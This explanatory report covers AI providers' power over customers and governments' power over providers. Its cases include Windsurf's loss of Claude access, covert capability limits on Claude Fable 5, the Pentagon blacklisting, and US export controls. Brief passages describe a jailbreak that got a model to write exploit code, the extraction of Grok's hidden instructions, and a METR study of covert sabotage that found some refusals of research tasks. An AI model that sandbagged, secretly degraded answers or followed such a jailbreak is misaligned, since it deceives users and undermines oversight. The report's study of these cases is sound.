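With less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) gives Windsurf's side, under the name of Cognition, which later bought the company. Windsurf could get some access to the same models from other hosts, but not enough for all its users, so it removed the models from its free plan and from trials of its paid plan, and warned of short-term capacity problems. To ease the shortage, it cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users could still run Claude inside Windsurf if they bought their own access key from Anthropic.

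*Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access mainly because of its expected sale to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that week that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep what it had for lasting partnerships. Windsurf had written in an earlier statement that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

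The reports about OpenAI are the best-supported explanation for why Anthropic turned Windsurf away. Because of the shortage, Anthropic might have had to turn away some customers, but that does not explain why it chose Windsurf. Competition is a less well-supported motive. Anthropic had just begun selling its own coding agent, Claude Code, to the same customers, but it kept supplying Cursor, a coding company that also competed with Claude Code, and Kaplan said he expected to work with Cursor for a long time.

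The financial cost is unknown because Windsurf did not say how much it lost in sales. The disruption lasted about six weeks, until 16 July 2025, when Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model they had previously needed their own API key to use. By then OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf had fallen through, so Anthropic's main reason for the cut-off no longer applied.

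Anthropic's decision to cut Windsurf's access to Claude was not leverage in the strict sense, because Anthropic made no public demand that Windsurf could have met to keep its access, but it may still affect what other customers do. A start-up built on Claude now has reason to fear that Anthropic might cut it off if it holds talks with OpenAI, and a buyer may offer less for a company that could lose its best model when it is sold.

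### Providers that compete with their customers

Conflicts like this become more likely as providers sell more products of their own. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) attributes this trend to models becoming interchangeable, much as Narayanan and Kapur do. Cursor built its coding tool largely on Anthropic's models, and by early 2026 Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's own Claude Code had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised services to those professions, fell sharply, although Brookings thinks investors overreacted.

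Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. On a broad reading, Anthropic could cut off any coding, legal or financial application that competes with one of its own. Brookings finds similar policies at Google and OpenAI, but the clauses it quotes from them cover only the development of competing models. Those clauses are less of a risk to a company that builds an application on Google's or OpenAI's models without training its own.

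Anthropic has enforced its terms against other AI developers at least twice. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, which had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models in coding, writing and safety before the launch of GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor while developing its own models. Both companies had frontier models of their own, so neither needed Claude to continue developing them. But comparing competing products is a normal part of research, and a smaller company may not know in advance which comparisons Anthropic will allow.

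Brookings doubts that refusing to supply an application developer would currently achieve much, because the developer could switch to an equally capable model from another company. If the large American providers all refused, it could use cheap Chinese open-weight models, as many start-ups already do. Windsurf's experience supports this view for companies that already offer several models. Windsurf could move users to other models within days, but it still had to ration Claude because many users wanted that model in particular.

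### When it pays to worsen a rival's access

A provider can also harm a competing application without cutting it off. Besanson works out when this would be profitable, in a model of *foreclosure*, which means shutting a rival out of a market by denying or worsening its access to something it needs. The model has one AI provider, which sells API access and also runs its own application. Several independent developers build competing applications on the same API, and consumers choose among them all. The quality of an application is

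*Q* = α*q* + (1 − α)*e*,

where *q* is the quality of its access to the AI model (its speed, reliability, context limits and features), *e* is the developer's own work and α is the weight of access in the total. With α at 0.75, a fall of 0.2 in *q* lowers the application's quality by 0.15. The developer would have to raise *e* by 0.6 to make up for it. In the model it does the opposite and invests less, because a worse application attracts fewer users and so earns less from each improvement.

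The provider moves first. It sets the API price and decides how good the access will be for its own application (*q*₁) and for its rivals (*q*₂). The rivals then decide whether to enter the market, and those that enter choose how much to invest and what to charge. The provider does best with a gap of

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (1/γ) × [α*ms*₁(1 − *s*₁ + *s*₂) − *p*ρη/*q*₂].

Here *m* is the provider's margin on its own application, *s*₁ is that application's market share and *s*₂ is the share of each rival. The API price is *p*, the probability that a rival enters is ρ, and η measures how strongly entry responds to the quality of access. A higher γ means that quality is more expensive to provide. The first term in the brackets is what the provider gains by favouring its own application, and the second is the API revenue it would lose by worsening access. Discrimination is profitable when the first term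 is larger, which is more likely when access matters a lot to users and the provider earns a high margin on its own product, and less likely when the API is expensive or rivals leave easily.

Suppose α is 0.75, *m* and γ are both 1, the provider's application has 40% of the market and each rival has 10%. The first term is then 0.21. If the second term is 0.13, the provider sets *q*₁ at 0.18 and *q*₂ at 0.10, a gap of 0.08. If the API price were three times as high and nothing else changed, the provider would raise *q*₂ to about 0.18 and the gap would disappear.

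Most of this gap comes from the cost of supplying good access, not from an attempt to hurt rivals. A provider that ignored the users it could win from rivals would still set *q*₂ at only about 0.114. The wish to take those users accounts for the remaining 0.014 of the gap. A regulator that found a gap between a provider's own product and its rivals' would therefore still need to find out what caused it.

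Besanson also considers two periods. In the first, the provider gives everyone equal access to attract developers, who spend money fitting their products to its API. In the second, it worsens their access until they would do equally well by leaving. If a developer would earn $5 million a year with another provider but would have to spend $2 million on the move, its current provider can reduce the developer's profit to $3 million before the developer leaves. Developers who foresee this may never enter the market.

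The model's main weakness is that it assumes a single provider. Besanson acknowledges that at least three companies sell such access to businesses, but argues that a developer whose product is built around one AI model's features may in practice have only one supplier. In the formula, η covers every way of escaping, including closing down, moving to another provider and moving only part of the work. Besanson leaves to future research a model with competing providers, which would separate these.

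Besanson's estimates for individual companies deserve little weight. He reports a gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products, and calls these figures a comparison of risks rather than measurements. He says readers can reproduce them by putting his listed values into the formula. But with his values for Google (α = 0.8, *m* = 0.4, γ = 1 and 20 rivals), the first term cannot exceed 0.084, whatever the market shares, so the formula cannot produce 0.27. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on these numbers. Besanson considers coding agents the market to watch at Anthropic, but he found no public evidence by April 2026 that the company gave Claude Code better access than its rivals.

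### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most capable class, Mythos, that it offered to everyone. It also set new conditions on customers' data and on what the model would do. Customers objected to both, and Anthropic changed both within months.

The condition on data affected organisations whose agreements with Anthropic said it would keep none of their prompts or answers. To use Fable 5, they had to let Anthropic keep both for 30 days, even if they bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to let employees read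 a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and to log all access.

For a bank or a law firm, this still meant that confidential material would stay on record for a month. Babu (2026) reports in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic could keep the material for up to two years if its software flagged it as a breach of the rules. Babu also relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the change.

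On 1 September Anthropic gave way and announced, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), a system that would store the monitoring data in customer-controlled cloud infrastructure. Anthropic had designed it with more than 100 customers, and eligible organisations could use Fable 5 without any retention until the system was ready. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributes the change to pressure from businesses and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. By 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

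The terms for Anthropic's other models had not changed, so a customer that refused the condition lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next-best model it could use. That difference was large enough for Anthropic to impose the condition, but not to keep it in place once customers organised and a competitor offered better terms. The September change was for enterprise customers and did not help people on the free, Pro and Max plans, whose conversations Anthropic was already keeping for safety purposes. Anthropic also planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra for it until it had more computing power, which left individual subscribers to accept the plan or leave.

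The second dispute was about restricted answers. When Anthropic's software detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic wanted to stop people using Fable 5 for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and admitted the software would also catch harmless requests. It expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced the biology cases by about 85%.

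When users asked Fable 5 about building frontier AI models, it would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without telling them. Its methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, which Willison (2026) preserves.

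Within hours, researchers objected to Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access for his research "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do such research, which would widen its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

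Anthropic apologised the next day and made the restriction visible. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. It blocks flagged API requests by default and gives a reason. Developers who see this can take the work to another provider. Under the hidden restriction, they might have built a product on a weakened answer without knowing it.

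The restriction remained, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, justifies it by citing the risk of speeding up other developers who may not have equivalent safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic from competition, and its effects alone are not enough to tell which motive mattered more. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it included its competitors Google and Microsoft, which Besanson counts as evidence for the safety explanation.

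Providers can also build restrictions into a model's training. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a secondary account written by ChatGPT-6, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and disclosed that it had limited the model's improvement in some skills that would speed up frontier AI development, such as designing better language models. Anthropic estimated that the model was about as good at these skills as the earlier Opus 5.5. Customers cannot get around such a limit by rewording their requests, because the model lacks the ability.

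### What models say about their makers

A provider can also influence what users learn about the provider itself. In February 2025 users discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok had instructions to disregard sources that said Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Hetzscholdt, an xAI engineering leader said an employee had changed the instructions without approval. Even if that is correct, one person was able to change the answers for everyone who asked. Users found out only because they could get Grok to reveal the text of its instructions, and a preference acquired in training would leave no such text.

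It is less certain that models generally favour their makers. According to Hetzscholdt's article, independent researchers found that several companies' models described their makers' controversies more favourably than comparable controversies at other firms. This second-hand summary is weak evidence that the effect exists and can't be used to estimate its size.

Measuring favouritism is hard because one company's record may really be worse than another's. Researchers can account for this by asking models from both companies the same questions. Suppose company A's model rates A's handling of a controversy at 6 out of 10 and B's handling of a similar one at 5, while B's model gives A 4 and B 5. Each model favours its own company by one point. If A's conduct had been better, both models should have rated A higher. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with the companies' names removed,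 to see whether the difference came from the facts or from the name.

An AI model may describe its provider favourably without the provider intending it. The company's own publications may be overrepresented in the training data, or its staff may have corrected false criticisms of their employer more carefully than false criticisms of others. The bias misleads users who rely on the answer whether or not it is deliberate, but only deliberate bias would be an exercise of power by the provider.

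### Secretly worse service

The hidden limits on Fable 5 are the best evidence that a provider can weaken answers to selected requests without users noticing. Anthropic itself disclosed the policy, in a 319-page document, and aimed it at a subject rather than at particular customers. The same kind of software could in principle identify questions about the provider's conduct or requests from a named organisation. There is no good evidence that any provider has secretly given its critics worse service.

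Users often suspect providers of degrading their services in other hidden ways. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026 developers accused Anthropic of quietly making changes that worsened Claude Code. Before Opus 4.7 was released, developers also complained that Opus 4.6 had declined, and some thought Anthropic had moved its computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that the complaints fit his model, in which a provider worsens its service once customers are locked in, but that a temporary chip shortage or a change in users' requests could look the same from outside.

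METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for covert sabotage of AI research in November 2026. According to Hetzscholdt's article, METR found that the model it tested often refused a handful of AI research tasks, but showed no meaningful sign of deliberately doing them badly. METR acknowledged that its methods could miss more sophisticated behaviour.

Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own product and through its API at the same time of day, and repeating this for months. Investigators could test for discrimination against critics the same way, by comparing a critic's account with an ordinary one on the same plan. They would need many requests, because a model's answers vary even without discrimination. If the ordinary account succeeded at a task 80% of the time and the critic's account 75%, they would need about 1,100 requests from each to have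 an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A large company could run that many, but a journalist or a small firm would probably see only a few bad answers and be unable to tell whether they were deliberate.

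## Governments as customers: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that relies on an AI provider has options that an ordinary customer lacks. It can forbid other companies from dealing with the provider, or order the provider to keep supplying. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense threatened to do both to Anthropic, in a dispute over what the military could use Claude for. The department, commonly known as the Pentagon, now calls itself the Department of War.

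### How Claude reached the military

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer, so the Pentagon had contracts with four frontier providers well before the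 dispute.

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for access to AI models. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer a year's access for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. For an agency with 10,000 employees and a usual price of $25 per employee per month, such a discount is worth $3 million a year. In the two-period model of switching costs, with δ at 0.9, a provider would offer this discount only if it expected at least $3.3 million in extra profit from the agency the following year. But a provider might accept less, because it may also have wanted the prestige of government use and because serving an agency costs it less than the list price.

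Claude Gov had fewer limits than the commercial version. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off, so it could not cut off the Pentagon as it had cut off Windsurf.

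### From contract talks to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

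Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a legal label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since using the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security and applying the label would imply that it was a danger, although both threats gave Anthropic a reason to accept.

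Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the formal determination on 3 March. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

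### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

Hegseth declared Anthropic a security risk and said in the same announcement that it would keep serving the military for up to six months. That 180-day period is the best public measure of how hard the Pentagon expected replacing Claude to be. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

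The Pentagon was evidently still using Claude in late August, when Lin's ruling referred to the version "currently in use". This is weaker evidence that the Pentagon needed Claude than it seems, because Lin had suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, which reduced the pressure to replace it quickly. Her order still left the Pentagon free to change providers.

Other agencies left much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. A year of nearly free access had not locked these agencies in. The State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model almost a year old, so its employees got a worse service even though OpenAI had much better models by then. Health department officials told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies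 and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that nobody had a complete list of what relied on Claude.

Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. GenAI.mil, the platform Claude was to have joined, had almost 1.7 million users by July, Nextgov/FCW reported. But most of those users probably wanted a general assistant, which several companies could supply. Replacing a model in a classified system requires security approval and tests of each task, so the agreement with OpenAI did not by itself give the Pentagon a working substitute.

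When the Pentagon cancelled its relationship with Anthropic, it gave itself six months to phase out the company's services, backed by the threat of prosecution. The order protected it from a sudden withdrawal in a way that no private customer could have copied. The threat may have been unnecessary, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another provider.

### Two courts, two laws

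Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin ruled on one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Congress sends challenges under the other law straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, which decided Anthropic's challenge in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
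|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the penalties | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Both laws define a supply chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a system or otherwise interfere with it. Anthropic argued in the D.C. Circuit that this definition requires ill intent, but Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, to "manipulate" a product means only to control it skilfully, and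 an openly declared restriction can count as manipulation.

The courts also focused on different technical risks. Michael warned in his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. The government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future model, though the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. Katsas pointed to restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Such restrictions can block tasks even if Anthropic cannot alter the model once it is installed. In the main example in Lin's account, from 2025, a public health agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

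The two courts disagreed on free speech. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The two bans had been in place for two years without any complaint about security, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

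Judge Karen Henderson dissented. As CCIA quotes her, she argued that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts "through deceptive means", so it did not cover a supplier that stated its terms openly. She objected that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would be a certain threat. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she said Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the opposite of her argument. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court, but it gives page numbers for its quotations. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also favours the narrower reading of the law and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own records describe other kinds of threat.

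On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

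### Who was constraining whom

The Pentagon's supporters think a private company tried to set military policy through its terms of service. Thayer (2026), who backed the government in court, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to a "mission-critical" provider keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. The argument is strong on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its bans only if the Pentagon called for permission at the time. If Claude were the only model that could do a job, the Pentagon would in effect be asking a company's consent for a military operation. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer also said Anthropic might announce new limits later.

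The Pentagon was also worried because, during an overseas operation, an Anthropic executive asked one of the military's software suppliers about the use of Claude. Michael took the question as a challenge to the operation, and Katsas thought it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The evidence before Lin did not show what the executive was worried about. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael did not name anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

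Anthropic's supporters see the dispute as a state punishing a supplier for refusing its terms. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a customer that dislikes a contract can buy elsewhere. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon chose a rarely used security law over ordinary procurement channels. Hegseth's announcement also went far beyond military purchasing. Read literally, it would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer airline customers' questions.

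In court the Justice Department gave up that literal reading. It said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and in some cases even to write software for military systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then the announcement had led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner to switch to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's post, and a threat can do damage in that time even if a court later finds it illegal.

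Each reading explains part of what the government did. The Pentagon had a plausible reason not to build a model into its weapons and command systems while it disagreed with the maker about how the model could be used. An early analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took this concern about reliability seriously but argued that the designation exceeded the law. Punishment better explains why the housing finance regulator had to give up Claude and why contractors were expected to stop using it for civilian work, since the concern about reliability cannot explain either measure.

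### What each side could do without the other

Most of the government's leverage over Anthropic came from its power over the company's other customers. Losing the Pentagon's direct business would hardly have hurt Anthropic, since the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of the company's annualized revenue of about $32.6 billion in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value.

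That estimate assumed that the measures would stay in force. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has cost it billions in lost business. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew quickly in the months after the injunction. Lin considered this growth poor evidence that the measures were harmless, because she had already suspended them. But it does show how much Anthropic's outside option depended on a court willing to act within a month.

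The Pentagon had good alternatives to Claude for ordinary office work, but it needed months to replace Claude in systems built around it. Those alternatives were good enough for Hegseth to reject the two bans, but Anthropic was also able to refuse his terms, so neither side got the concession it wanted. The government may have gained more from the dispute's effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a provider negotiating with the Pentagon now has a clear idea of what could happen if it refuses. However, these associations were supporting Anthropic, and no public evidence shows that another provider dropped a limit out of fear.

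New models can also quickly change each side's bargaining position. In April 2026, weeks after the blacklisting, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Lin took this as a sign that the government did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The episode also suggests that officials could do without Claude more easily when competitors had similar models.

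If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same bans as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have found them much harder to reject, and the four companies would have had a real say in how the military used AI. The Pentagon would have had to accept the bans, adapt an open-weight model to its own needs or try to force a company to supply it under the Defense Production Act.

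## Countries that rely on foreign providers

The US government could threaten Anthropic with American procurement and defence laws. Other governments that use Claude have no comparable power over the company, and Washington can order it to stop serving them. The four leading providers are all American, so most countries are in this position. The European Union gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside its borders, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

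### Control of a network's central points

Hirschman studied the dependence that arises when one country trades with another. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a state can also gain power from its place in a network. For example, banks around the world send each other payment instructions through a shared messaging system. A state with authority over that system can cut a foreign bank off from all the others, even if the bank does no business in that state.

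Farrell and Newman call the power to deny others access to a network the *chokepoint effect*, and the power to watch what they send the *panopticon effect*. To use either power, a state needs legal authority over the companies that run the network's hubs, the few points through which most traffic passes. It also needs laws and agencies that let it compel those companies to act. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies met both conditions and could both spy on users and exclude them. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no legal means of making them shut out another country.

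Other scholars, including Keohane and Nye, expect such advantages to shrink over time because networks have several hubs and new ones appear. AI already has a second hub in China. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, as of May 2025. Leaving an AI provider is also easier than leaving a payment system, because a hospital can change AI models on its own, while a bank needs the payment system that other banks use.

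The United States has authority over the leading providers, but until June 2026 it was unclear whether American law allowed the government to stop them from serving foreigners.

### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

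At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The requirement covered people abroad, people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

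The government said it was concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks compared the result to a working cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios' *Scoop* that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

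Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It tested eight other models, including a competitor's and an open-weight one from China, and all could write the same code. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. But The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government also feared a China-linked group had gained access to the model. That fear would better explain why the order applied to foreigners.

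On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. As concessions, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. Washington had made no public demand of any foreign government.

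In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied with the request, although it said this was not how it preferred to release models, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing and deliberately avoided a licensing system, but after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason not to refuse. The government lifted the limits in early July, once Commerce's testing centre had examined the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

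| Period | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Everyone | Glasswing members | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Selected US organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| Early July | Everyone | Selected US organisations | Approved companies, then everyone |

In the last days of June, most foreign customers could use neither Anthropic's newest model nor OpenAI's. The two companies are rivals and had not coordinated, but both are subject to the US government. A country that uses both providers in case of a dispute with one is therefore still vulnerable if it has a dispute with the US government.

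### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds: a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The government had never before used these grounds to restrict every foreigner.

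The main dispute is whether using an AI model remotely counts as an "export". When someone in Seoul sends Claude a question, the answer is sent to Korea but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The US Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

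Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government's stronger argument, according to Rozenshtein, is that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon may itself be controlled technology. This would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to ban every use of the model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

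Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Claude and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government over the export order on 23 June, claiming that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. Even if the court had moved as fast as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon dispute, where an injunction took 27 days, it would not have ruled until 9 July. A government can therefore impose a short cut-off even if its legal authority is doubtful, as long as the provider obeys.

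### What customers and governments did

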